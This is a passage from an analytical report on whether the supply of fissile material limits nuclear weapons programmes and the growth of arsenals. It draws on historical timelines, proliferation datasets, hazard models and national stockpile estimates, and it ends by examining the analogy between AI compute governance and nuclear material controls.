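| Prototype enrichment plant already in place | 216 weeks to a first weapon (about 4 years) |

In these estimates, a crash programme saves only about a quarter of the time. A prototype plant saves less than a year compared with the crash programme, and a little over two years compared with the normal pace. The state would still have to make its HEU during the 216 weeks, so that figure includes more than weapon work. Harney and colleagues also estimated how long a state would take if it stole HEU metal and could skip enrichment.

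The totals are plausible for a state with limited means. China took about six and a half years from the start of construction at Lanzhou to its first test, the same as the estimate for the normal schedule, although it had Soviet machines and was making one device instead of six. But a programme can be faster than these estimates. The Manhattan Project went from breaking ground on its first big enrichment plant to Hiroshima in two and a half years, half the estimate for the crash programme, by spending on a scale few governments could match.

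The four-year figure for a state with its enrichment plant already in place seems at first to contradict the history. Britain, China and the Soviet Union all tested within about seven months of having enough material.

They did not wait, because they had done most of the weapon work while building their plants. Suppose a state's designers need four years for everything that doesn't require fissile material, and two months to finish the device once they have it. If its plant takes six years to produce the material and both jobs start together, the test comes two months after the material arrives. If the state instead steals the material on the first day, all the weapon work comes after the theft, and the test comes four years and two months later.

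Sagan objects that Harney and colleagues assumed the state had not secretly completed most of the weapon tasks before its HEU was ready. They also based their estimates on American practice, with its careful testing and high standards of safety and reliability. They allowed 24 weeks to test the gun, 24 to build a mock-up for fitting the bomb to its delivery vehicle, and 40 to finalise the design. A government in a hurry could cut much of this work, saving up to 88 weeks if none of the tasks overlapped. Sagan adds that the schedule could instead be too short, because many states would manage the project less competently than the Americans.

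The historical programmes give a rough idea of how long weapon work takes at an ordinary pace.

| Programme | Weapon work | Making enough material for one device |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5 years 4 months (June 1947 to October 1952) | Over 6½ years |
| France | 4 years 11 months (March 1955 to February 1960) | 6 to 7 years |
| China | Under 5 years (early 1960 to October 1964) | About 6 years |
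| South Africa | About 5 years (1972 to 1977) | 8 to 9 years |

In all four countries the weapon work took about five years and the material took longer. The British, French and Chinese figures run up to the test, so they include the final months of work on the material, and some of the designers may have slowed down to match the plants. Those three countries therefore probably needed less than five years. South Africa's designers were not waiting for the material, but they were a small team and the device they finished was crude. Los Alamos, with several thousand people, needed less than two and a half years, even though it had to abandon one design.

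In Britain, France and China, the weapon work took only one to two years less than producing the material. A state that started its weapon work two or three years after starting its plant could easily have material but no bomb, as France did. So could a state that received HEU as a gift. The weapon design that Pakistan reportedly got from China along with HEU would have been almost as valuable as the material if Pakistan's own designers were not ready.

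Iran is the most important recent case. The 216-week figure was meant for a state like Iran, with a working enrichment plant, that then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If American intelligence was right that Iran had a weapons programme until 2003, Iran might already have completed some of the tasks on the list. Its 2025 stock of 60% enriched uranium needed further enrichment for a weapon, but that would have taken far less time than the weapon work in any of the four programmes above. The time Iran needed to build a bomb in 2025 therefore depended mainly on how much its designers had finished before 2003, which foreign governments could only estimate.

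## How do researchers date bomb programmes, and what do the comparisons show?

Foreign governments could only guess how much weapon work Iran had finished by 2003. Historians have the same difficulty with most other programmes, because governments rarely announce that they have started one. Political scientists have still compiled lists of dates since the 1980s, to compare the states that got the bomb with those that did not. The lists differ on when many programmes began, and sometimes on whether a country had one at all.

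### What counts as a start?

Most statistical work relies on two sets of dates. Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) identifies three stages on the path to a weapon, which researchers usually call exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006) lists the years in which each state had a weapons programme. In their introduction to a journal issue on proliferation, Gartzke and Kroenig wrote that most contributors used these measures or improved on them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, treated Singh and Way's categories as the "truth" when it checked a model for predicting proliferation.

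Jo and Gartzke date a weapons programme from the year a country's highest decision-maker authorised it to the year the highest decision-maker ended it. This works fairly well for the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, because their dates are reasonably reliable. For other states, they use the year in which there seems to have been a noticeable increase in nuclear activity, such as buying or building large reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants.

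That second rule could bias a comparison of material with weapon work. If a programme is dated from when a state begins to build plants, earlier work by its designers doesn't count, and weapon work seems to begin no sooner than work on the material. Jo and Gartzke also leave Egypt off their list because it never acquired the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. Excluding states that failed to obtain material removes what may be the best evidence that material is hard to get. Egypt is an uncertain example, though. According to Sagan, President Nasser gave the programme a low priority and a small budget, partly because the man in charge was an ally of his chief rival.

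In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Koch (2014) compared Jo and Gartzke's start dates with other histories and chose a different answer for 11 of 24 states. Four of the 11 (Australia, Switzerland, Libya and Syria) do not appear in Jo and Gartzke's list. Koch moved Sweden's date from 1946 to 1952 to mark the political decision rather than the first gathering of resources. Koch also moved North Korea's date from 1982 to 1968, a cautious estimate, because the country was already building weapons facilities by the late 1970s and the decision must have come earlier.

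The two lists agree on eight of the ten states that eventually built a bomb, all except North Korea and South Africa. Koch dates the South African programme from 1974 and says Jo and Gartzke date it from 1975, but their codebook gives 1971.

Researchers also disagree on how many programmes there have been. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of the same paper by Bleek gives 16 launches. Jo and Gartzke's codebook lists 21 states with programmes, and Koch lists 24.

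### What counts as the end?

A test is the easiest end point to put a date on. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, lists eight states that had tested by 2006. But Israel has never announced a test, and South Africa built its bombs without one. Jo and Gartzke therefore date possession separately from testing. They chose 1966 for Israel because it was ready that year to assemble all the components. The historian Avner Cohen, whom they cite, dates Israel's first device to 1967 and its first deployed weapons to 1969.

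India is harder to classify. It tested in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke do not count it as a nuclear power until 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. On that definition India took 24 years from its first authorised programme, compared with ten years to the test.

Sagan adds that states want different things from a programme. Outsiders often say that Japan, which has separated plutonium from its power reactors, could build a bomb in six months to a year. After North Korea's 2006 test, an internal Japanese study reportedly put the time at three to five years. That estimate covered a warhead small enough for a missile, a new reactor and a larger reprocessing plant. Both estimates could be right, since one is for a single bomb and the other is for the beginnings of an arsenal.

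### The missing date

Testing whether material sets the pace requires a third date, when a state first had enough material for a device. Jo and Gartzke do not give this date, but they do estimate each country's capacity to make weapons by counting how many of seven resources it has: uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, production of nitric acid, and electricity. There is no count of explosives specialists, so they use as a proxy whether the country makes or assembles motor vehicles and makes radios or televisions.

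Sagan objects that this index omits HEU and plutonium. In its 2001 data, Trinidad and Tobago ranks above North Korea in capacity to build nuclear weapons, although North Korea had already separated plutonium. South Africa falls short of the maximum score, although it had built six bombs and still held 450 to 600 kg of HEU.

*Nuclear Latency Dataset*, by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012, with their purpose, their years of operation and whether they had foreign help. "Latency" here means being able to build a bomb without having built one. The current version has 253 plants. An earlier one had 241 plants in 31 countries, and only ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. The list cannot by itself show when a state first had enough material for a bomb, because many of the plants were laboratories that made very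 little, and others took years to work properly.

Sagan suggested in 2010 that researchers study the time between a state's first weapon-usable material and its first weapon, but he warned that firm dates would be hard to find. The histories of six states are good enough to attempt an estimate.

### Six programmes compared

The start dates in this table come from Jo and Gartzke, except for China's. Jo and Gartzke date the Chinese decision to 15 January 1956, but the meeting where it was made took place on 15 January 1955. Koch uses 1956 in one appendix and 1955 in another.

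| State | Start | Enough material for a device | First test | Share of the time spent obtaining material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1942 | About May 1945 | July 1945 | About 95% |
| Soviet Union | February 1943 | April 1949 or later | August 1949 | At least 94% |
| Britain | October 1941 | August 1952 | October 1952 | 98% |
| France | December 1954 | June 1958 to mid-1959 | February 1960 | 67% to 89% |
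| China | January 1955 | January to May 1964 | October 1964 | 92% to 96% |
| India | Late 1964 | Late 1965 to mid-1966 | May 1974 | 10% to 17% |

The share is the time from the start of a programme to having enough material for a bomb, divided by the time from the start to the first test. China's programme started in January 1955, and Lanzhou first made weapon-grade uranium 108 months later, in January 1964. The test came in October 1964, after 117 months, which gives a share of about 92%. But the first uranium was not enough for a bomb. If China had enough by the end of March, the share is 94%, and if it had enough only in May, when workers finished the first core, it is 96%. Using Jo and Gartzke's start date of January 1956 would lower the 92% to 91%.

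In four of the six programmes, more than nine-tenths of the time to a test had passed before the state had enough fissile material, and the test followed soon after. These four states are all recognised nuclear powers, and France is the only one of the five that does not fit the pattern. Jo and Gartzke write that the five developed devices almost as soon as they had the technology.

France also shows how much the share depends on the start date. Its gap between material and test was somewhere between 7 and 20 months, whichever start date is used. The test came 61½ months after December 1954, when Mendès France held his meeting, which gives the 67% to 89% in the table. It came 91 months after July 1952, when parliament voted the money for the reactors, and counting from then raises the share to between 78% and 92%. Counting from April 1958, when Gaillard ordered a test, lowers it to between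 9% and 68%.

If *G* is the material-to-test gap and *T* is the time from start to test, the share of the programme that passed before the material was available is 1 − *G*/*T*. For the same gap, a longer programme has a higher share. Britain's gap was about two months, so any start date before 1951 would give it a share of about 90% or more. Moving the start from October 1941 to January 1947 hardly changes the share, although it cuts Britain's time to bomb from eleven years to under six.

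A high share is weak evidence by itself for the same reason a short gap is. Penney's team had been working for more than five years by the time Britain had enough plutonium. If the weapon had needed all of that time, the share would still be 98%.

India's low share comes from a political delay. If the programme is dated from 1972, when Indira Gandhi authorised a second project, the share is zero because India already had the plutonium. By that dating the bomb took about two years, but this understates the weapon work. Jo and Gartzke mention in a footnote that scientists at Trombay kept developing explosives between 1967 and 1971, after Gandhi had cancelled the first project. Their rule treats these as years without a programme because no leader had authorised the work.

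### How a hazard model works

All six states in the table succeeded. To include states that failed or are still trying, researchers use hazard models like Kroenig's, which come from the study of survival times in medicine and engineering. The hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

Suppose 20 states are trying to build a bomb. Two succeed in the first year, so the hazard that year is 2/20, or 10%. In the second year 18 states are still trying and three succeed, so the hazard is 3/18, or about 17%. If a state gives up in the third year, it counts as still trying until then and drops out of the calculation afterwards. An average of completed programmes would leave that state out entirely, even though its years without success are also evidence of how hard the task is.

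Koch uses the most common version, the Cox model, to study what makes governments start programmes. It has the form

hazard in year *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard, which can rise or fall from year to year. Each *x* is a characteristic of the state, such as its wealth, and each *b* is a number that the model estimates from the data. Raising an *x* by one multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*). For a state with a rival that had nuclear weapons or was seeking them, Koch's estimate of *b* was 2.40. Since exp(2.40) is about 11, such a state was about eleven times as likely to start a programme in any given year as a similar state without such a rival. (Koch rounds this to ten.)

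Koch's standard error implies that the true figure could plausibly lie between about 2.6 and 46 times. The model used 3,258 observations, each covering one country in one year, but these contain at most 24 decisions to start a programme. Adding more years in which countries such as Denmark or Peru started no programme does little to make up for having so few decisions.

With so few events, a single country or date can change the result. When Koch replaced the new start dates with Jo and Gartzke's, the effect of a nuclear rival just missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. The effect of threats from stronger conventional armies was no longer significant when Koch removed either Israel or Pakistan. The model also assumes that every state will eventually start a programme. Koch acknowledges this and proposes a later version to separate states that might want a bomb from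 those that never will.

A hazard model could in principle test whether material sets the pace, but it would need separate dates for the material and the weapon work, which existing studies lack. Kroenig found that sensitive foreign help made a state about eight times as likely to get the bomb, but he combined weapon designs, HEU and enrichment plants in a single variable, so his result cannot show which of them saved time. Even with better dates, researchers would have few successes to compare, because only ten states have ever built the bomb.

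### Why did later programmes take longer?

The strongest evidence that scarce technology was not the main obstacle is that later programmes took longer. In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated that successful programmes launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those launched later took about 17, even though by then centrifuges had made enrichment plants far smaller and much more information about reactors and bombs was public.

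Jo and Gartzke's start dates give a similar answer, but Koch's do not. The calculation below ends each programme at its first test, except for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, where it uses the date when Jo and Gartzke say the state had a weapon.

| | Jo and Gartzke's start dates | Koch's start dates |
|---|---|---|
| Successful programmes begun before 1970 | 7 | 8 |
| Average time to bomb | 7.9 years | 11.6 years |
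| Successful programmes begun after 1970 | 3 | 2 |
| Average time to bomb | 15.7 years | 10 years |

North Korea causes nearly all of the difference. Jo and Gartzke date the start of its programme to 1982, so it took 24 years and was the slowest of the later programmes. Koch dates the start to 1968, which puts it among the earlier programmes, where its 38 years raise the average by almost four. The comparison is between seven states and three, and one uncertain date can reverse the result, so it is weak evidence.

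Success rates support Hymans better. By Koch's dates, eight of the 16 states that started before 1970 built a bomb, compared with two of the eight that started later. Moving North Korea to the later group makes it seven of 15 against three of nine, which narrows the gap but does not reverse it. Some later states, such as South Korea, stopped under American pressure, so failure does not always indicate technical trouble. But an average over successful programmes also leaves out slow ones that have not produced a bomb. Jo and Gartzke date the resumption of Iran's programme to 1984, and after more than forty years without a bomb it is still not included in the average.

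Hymans blames management. He argues that the early nuclear powers mostly let their scientists and engineers run the work, while many later leaders interfered, promoted favourites and demanded quick results, which ruined the professional habits that a large project needs. He expects the worst performance from what he calls neopatrimonial regimes, in which one person rules without checks and uses the state's resources to reward followers. Sagan cites Romania, where the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the programme and hired scientists mainly for their willingness to support her campaign for the Nobel Prize in chemistry.

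This explanation would conflict with the claim that fissile material sets the pace if bad management had mainly delayed work on the weapon itself. Two of the three later successes suggest that it didn't. South Africa had a device ready more than two years before it had the HEU for it. Pakistan, by Koch's dates, started in 1972 and made weapon-grade uranium in 1983. That same year it tested a device without weapon-grade material, which suggests that its designers were not far behind. Its aircraft could deliver a bomb by 1986, so 11 of those 14 years passed before it had the uranium. Both countries' delays came largely before they had the material. Bad management may explain why enrichment took so long, but the rest of the programme still had to wait for it.

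North Korea fits this less well. It probably had enough plutonium for a bomb by 1992, ten years after Jo and Gartzke's start date, but it did not test one until 2006. The deal with the United States froze its plutonium work for about eight of those 14 years. Its weak first explosion suggests that the weapon work also had problems, possibly because of poor management. But this is only one case, and the freeze makes the effect of management hard to isolate.

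A 2005 PNNL study, which Sagan reviews, also suggests that the later delays were in making the fissile material. It compared how long countries took to produce significant quantities with each technology.

| Technology | Countries that tried it | Countries that succeeded | Average time to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 6 | 5 | 6 years |
| Centrifuges | 18 | 7 | 14 years |
| Aerodynamic enrichment | 3 | 1 | 18 years |
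| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 10 years |

Centrifuges took eight years longer than diffusion on average, which is equal to most of the ten-year difference that Hymans found. The comparison is loose because the study included civilian programmes in rich countries, which had no reason to hurry. The study must also count from an earlier stage than the table of six programmes does. South Africa, presumably the one success with aerodynamic enrichment, made HEU seven or eight years after construction began, so the study's average of 18 years probably includes a decade of laboratory research. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that later states got their material quickly and then struggled with the bomb.

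Sagan accepts that management matters, but he doubts that regime type is a reliable guide. North Korea produced fissile material despite sanctions, although Hymans puts it in the neopatrimonial group. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought, even though the regime was corrupt and its officials exaggerated their progress out of fear.

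Koch's results partly support Hymans. Koch recorded every decision to speed up a programme and found that governments with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to make one, while more militarised governments were less likely to. But deciding to speed up a programme does not always make it faster. Pakistan's leaders ordered accelerations in the mid-1970s and again in 1977, but producing weapon-grade uranium still took until 1983. In 1990 Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months, but Iraq did not have enough fissile material and could not produce it in that time.

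Other changes since 1970 could have slowed programmes without any failure of management. Governments tightened export controls, which Sagan notes affect late developers more than early ones. States also had more reason to hide what they were doing. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes states that hedge, keeping the option of a bomb open, from states that sprint for one and states that hide. He argues that the choice affects their chance of success. Hiding probably slows producing fissile material more than designing the weapon, since a few dozen designers are much easier to conceal than an enrichment plant.

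## Does fissile material limit how fast an arsenal grows after the first test?

A state that has tested a bomb has a working design and people who know how to build it. If fissile material is still its scarcest resource, the number of warheads it can add each year is its yearly output of material divided by the amount in each warhead. For a weapon that uses both plutonium and HEU, the limit is the smaller of the results for the two materials.

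### How much material goes into a warhead

Early bombs used a lot of fissile material, about 6 kg of plutonium at Nagasaki and 64 kg of HEU at Hiroshima. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government statement that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough for a weapon, and unofficial estimates of about 12 kg for HEU. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) assume that Pakistan's simpler warheads each use 5 to 6 kg of plutonium or 15 to 18 kg of HEU. FAS regularly publishes estimates of every country's arsenal.

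A modern hydrogen bomb normally contains both plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Analysts often assume averages of about 3 kg of plutonium and 15 to 25 kg of HEU per warhead. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of HEU for weapons, potentially enough for about 1,000 warheads. That is about 2.9 kg of plutonium and 14 kg of HEU each, roughly in line with the usual averages.

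The same article reports estimates that two new Chinese reactors could make more than 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. That is enough for 110 warheads a year at 3 kg each, or 82 at 4 kg each. Cutting the plutonium in each warhead from 4 kg to 3 kg would therefore add 28 warheads a year without a new reactor. The 110 warheads would also need 1.65 to 2.75 tonnes of HEU.

### The first five years

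The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet and British ones are unofficial estimates.

| Years after first test | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 170 | 120 | 15 |
| 5 | 299 | 150 | 20 |

The American arsenal grew much more slowly at first than General Groves had planned. At the rate he forecast in April 1945, one implosion bomb every ten days, the United States would have had more than sixty by the middle of 1947, but it had 13. The war had ended, many scientists had left Los Alamos, and neutrons were making the graphite in the Hanford reactors swell. The operators feared the reactors would soon become unusable, so they shut down the oldest in 1946 and ran the other two at reduced power.

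Plutonium was scarce, but HEU was not, because Oak Ridge kept making it and the only tested uranium bomb, the gun-type design, used so much that few people wanted to build more. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested new implosion designs in the Pacific that needed less plutonium and could also use HEU, as Oppenheimer had proposed in 1945. The arsenal grew from 50 bombs in mid-1948 to 299 two years later.

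The new designs do not explain all of this growth. The rise from 13 to 50 probably came too early to owe much to them, and Hanford restarted its oldest reactor in 1948 and opened a new one in October 1949. But the new designs, unlike the reactors, let the country use HEU it had already made. Until 1948 Los Alamos had no good way to use that material, so both weapon design and the shortage of plutonium were holding back the arsenal.

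Soviet warhead numbers follow plant output more closely. Reactor A had made about 35 kg of plutonium by the end of 1949, enough for five or six Nagasaki-type bombs, and the August test used one of them. This is consistent with the estimate of five bombs in 1950. By 1951, according to Grape and colleagues, the Soviet Union was also making about 1 kg of HEU a day. At 15 to 25 kg per weapon, that would have been enough for 15 to 24 more bombs a year. The first Soviet test to use HEU took place that October.

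Britain had planned for fifteen bombs a year but seems to have added about five. The Windscale reactors fell short of their design output, and Capenhurst made no HEU until 1954. Britain also used some of its material in nine test explosions by the end of 1956. With material this scarce, the 15% cut in the plutonium needed for Britain's first device was valuable, because the same saving in every bomb would give about 18% more bombs from the same reactors.

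### When material stopped being the limit

The United States stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964 and plutonium for weapons in 1988. It kept making HEU for other uses, mainly naval reactors, until 1992. The other four recognised nuclear powers have also stopped making both materials for weapons, as far as outsiders can tell. The dates and stocks below come from estimates by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, in an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The last two columns show each stock divided by the number of usable warheads.

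| State | Production for weapons | Warheads | Plutonium per warhead | HEU per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | HEU ended 1988, plutonium 2010 | 4,400 | 20 kg | 153 kg |
| United States | HEU ended 1964, plutonium 1988 | 3,700 | 10 kg | 98 kg |
| China | HEU ended 1987, plutonium 1991 | 620 | 4.7 kg | 23 kg |
| France | HEU ended 1996, plutonium 1992 | 290 | 21 kg | 86 kg |
| Britain | HEU ended 1962, plutonium 1995 | 225 | 14 kg | 98 kg |
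| India | Plutonium continues | 190 | 3.8 kg | None |
| Pakistan | Both continue | 170 | 3.6 kg | 32 kg |
| Israel | Plutonium probably continues | 90 | 9.7 kg | 3 kg |
| North Korea | Probably both continue | 60 | 0.7 kg | 6 to 31 kg |

These ratios are rough because they count material in retired warheads and in reserve, and one analysis puts France's HEU at less than half the figure used here. Still, Russia, the United States, France and Britain all have several times as much plutonium per warhead as a modern weapon needs. At 3 kg per warhead, the 38.4 tonnes of American plutonium would be enough for almost 13,000 warheads, about three and a half times as many as the country is estimated to have (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*).

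These countries have the surplus because they cut their arsenals after the Cold War and kept most of the material. France says it will make new weapons as needed from the material it freed in the 1990s, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The United States has declared 49.4 tonnes of plutonium surplus to military needs, on top of the 38.4 tonnes. Most of the surplus is still inside weapon components.

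The United States lacks the capacity to make plutonium cores, which the industry calls pits. The plant that made them during the Cold War, Rocky Flats in Colorado, stopped production in 1989. The trade publication Exchange Monitor (2026) reports that the government is trying to expand production at Los Alamos and at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A federal law calls for 80 cores a year by 2030. At 3 kg each, these would use 240 kg of plutonium a year, so the existing 38.4 tonnes would last 160 years. Doubling the supply of plutonium would therefore not speed up production of cores.

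Missiles can also slow an arsenal's growth, because new warheads for a missile have little use until the missile is built. The next American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late.

### India

Of the nine nuclear powers, India is probably the one whose arsenal depends most on how much fissile material it produces. The FAS estimates that India has made enough military plutonium for 140 to 225 warheads and may have assembled 190, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). The range reflects uncertainty about the stock, which the IPFM puts at 730 kg, give or take 170. At 4 kg per warhead, the central estimate is enough for about 182, so India may have turned nearly all of its plutonium into warheads.

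India is adding to its stock of weapons plutonium slowly. According to IPFM's *Countries* page on India, the Dhruva reactor still makes plutonium for weapons. If Dhruva makes as much plutonium per unit of power as the CIRUS reactor did, it produces 10 to 18 kg a year, enough for two to four warheads. SIPRI's estimate of India's arsenal also rose only slightly during 2025.

But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kristensen and Korda explain that they base their warhead estimates partly on how much fissile material a country has probably made, as well as on what they can observe of its forces, so the estimates will naturally rise and fall with the material. The Week notes that the future size of India's arsenal also depends on how many launchers it deploys.

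The limit is also partly India's choice. India owns about 10 more tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors, more than ten times its military stock. This plutonium contains less of the isotope that weapon designers prefer, but the IPFM considers it usable even in a first-generation weapon. India plans to use it as fuel for breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use. If India used it in weapons instead, plutonium would no longer limit its arsenal.

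### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan makes more fissile material than it uses. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it produces enough for 14 to 27 new warheads a year but adds perhaps 5 to 10. Even 5 to 10 may be too high for recent years, since their estimate of the arsenal has stayed at about 170 warheads since 2023. They calculate that Pakistan's whole stock of material could in theory supply 308 to 569 warheads. The range is wide mostly because the size of its HEU stock is uncertain, at about 3.8 to 6.8 tonnes.

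Calculating an arsenal's size directly from fissile material is a frequent oversimplification. Pakistan probably keeps some material in reserve, and it has too few launchers for several hundred warheads. Some of its launchers also have non-nuclear roles. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that Pakistan would have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020. The forecast was far too low, partly because Pakistan later fielded several new weapon systems.

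Better warhead design is helping Pakistan as well. Adding tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to a warhead increases its explosive power and lets designers use less fissile material. Kristensen and colleagues cite a study estimating that Pakistan could have made 690 grams of tritium by the end of 2020, enough for over 100 weapons.

However, a state makes tritium in reactors that could have made plutonium instead. The IPFM estimates that Israel has about 870 kg of plutonium, assuming that the Dimona reactor has spent part of its time since 1997 making tritium. Without tritium production, the total could have reached 1,150 kg, and the extra 280 kg would be enough for 70 warheads at 4 kg each.

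North Korea's arsenal is much harder to estimate. SIPRI thinks it had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had material for at least 90, so a lack of material does not seem to be the only thing limiting its arsenal. Its plutonium, about 40 kg, would be enough for only ten warheads at 4 kg each, so most of the others must rely on HEU. Independent estimates of its HEU run from 330 to 1,860 kg, enough for 18 to 124 warheads at 15 to 18 kg each. No inspector has been able to visit its enrichment plants for years, so it is unclear whether North Korea has enough HEU for 30 more warheads or for none. It is expanding its enrichment, and IPFM reported a new enrichment facility there in June 2026.

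### China

China has expanded its arsenal faster than any other country in recent years, although outsiders believe it stopped making HEU and plutonium for weapons decades ago. It has been drawing on old stocks, which were large enough for the number of warheads to double in five years. The growth has since slowed. SIPRI's estimate rose only from about 600 to 620 during 2025, and the Pentagon also reports slower warhead production.

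Schneider, an analyst at an American think tank that favours a stronger nuclear force, argues that the slowdown "cannot be explained by a shortage of fissile material". In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) cites one estimate that China has enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 weapons and another that it has enough fissile material for 3,878. The first range includes the FAS figure of about 1,000. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with the IPFM's estimate of China's stocks, which would be enough for only about 1,900 weapons even if China built separate bombs from each material, using 4 kg of plutonium or 12 kg of HEU apiece.

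Schneider and the FAS analysts therefore agree that China still has material for several hundred more warheads. The slower growth must have another cause, such as limits on core or missile production, or a decision by the leadership. Satellite images show new construction at Pingtong, where China is believed to make its plutonium cores.

Fissile material would constrain China more once it has about 1,000 warheads, a number the Pentagon expects it to pass by 2030. FAS thinks further expansion would probably require new production. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but its recent reports omit that figure. At 3 kg each, 1,500 warheads would need 4.5 tonnes of plutonium, 1.6 tonnes more than China has. Two reactors making a combined 330 kg a year would take almost five years to produce the difference, so they would have to run at full output from about 2030 to meet the 2035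 date.

HEU would be easier to get. The civilian enrichment plant at Emeishan alone has roughly a hundred times the capacity of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta.

The two reactors are breeders at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province. The first began running at low power in mid-2023. The Pentagon's 2025 report said it was probably still being tested and the second was under construction, but more recent satellite images suggest the first may now be operating. China says both are for civilian use, and some experts consider breeders a very inefficient way to make weapon-grade plutonium.

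Russia supplies the first reactor's fuel under an agreement that covers the reactor's whole working life, and IPFM notes that the use of Russian fuel and technology rules out military use of the plutonium. An industry source told the panel that the second reactor also uses Russian fuel. If China keeps to those terms, it will have to get extra plutonium for weapons elsewhere. It has built two plants at Jinta, in Gansu province, to reprocess used fuel from power reactors, and has started building a third.

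## Why is compute compared with fissile material, and where does the comparison fail?

A state that wants to build more warheads than its stock of plutonium allows has to run reactors and wait. Some researchers think that AI developers depend similarly on computing power, or compute. A developer trains a model by using specialised chips to run an enormous number of calculations over a body of data. Large developers keep tens of thousands of these chips in data centres. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers that fits in a computer file.

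Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the comparison in detail. They wanted to know which part of AI development governments could regulate. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and the paper argues that compute is the easiest to regulate, for four reasons:

- Inspectors can find it. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes.
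- Its owner can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.
- Officials can count chips and measure how fast they run.
- Few companies make it. Some steps in chip production depend on a single company, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control.

Other writers have based policy proposals on the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses several, including one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Their plan to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors includes securing advanced chips, much as governments secure fissile material.

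### Is a chip like uranium or like a centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues give two versions of the comparison. In a diagram, they put chips in the place of yellowcake. Enrichment turns yellowcake into low-enriched uranium or HEU, and training similarly uses chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. In a footnote, they say that a chip is more like a centrifuge, because it does the processing, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Data then takes the place of the uranium.

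The footnote's version is better for thinking about time. A plant uses up its yellowcake, but it can reuse its centrifuges to enrich uranium for more bombs, just as a developer can reuse its chips to train more models. Compute then corresponds to separative work, the effort of enrichment, and the trained model to the HEU. A state with few centrifuges can still make enough HEU for a bomb if it waits long enough, and a developer with few chips can likewise still train a model.

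### Can anyone withhold chips?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American researchers on technology and security, reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They mainly object that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can withhold from everyone else. They contrast chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which they call specialised minerals that are not widely available.

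This contrast is too strong. States make plutonium and HEU from uranium rather than mining them. The Soviet Union found enough uranium despite Western efforts to buy up the world's supply, but the plants to make plutonium and HEU were much harder to get than the ore. Chips are scarce for a similar reason, since few companies know how to make them.

Supporters of compute controls reply to the objection that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, that it relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and that better algorithms can partly replace chips.

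All three points have nuclear parallels, and controls still caused delay in those cases. Pakistan and Iran bought centrifuge parts through intermediaries, and Iran needed nineteen years to enrich a tiny amount of uranium. Smuggling therefore shows that controls leak, but not that a follower can get as many chips as it wants. Centrifuge technology spread, but over decades. Bomb designers also learned to use less material. Because chip production is concentrated, chips can be withheld well enough to delay some followers for now. How long this lasts depends mainly on how soon China can make comparable chips.

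Chips are easier to smuggle than fissile material because they give off no radiation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this makes chips harder to detect at ports and borders, and that nuclear inspectors rely on radiation for much of their work. A large cluster, however, is hard to hide because it is big and uses a lot of power, although a government might put one underground or inside another industrial site.

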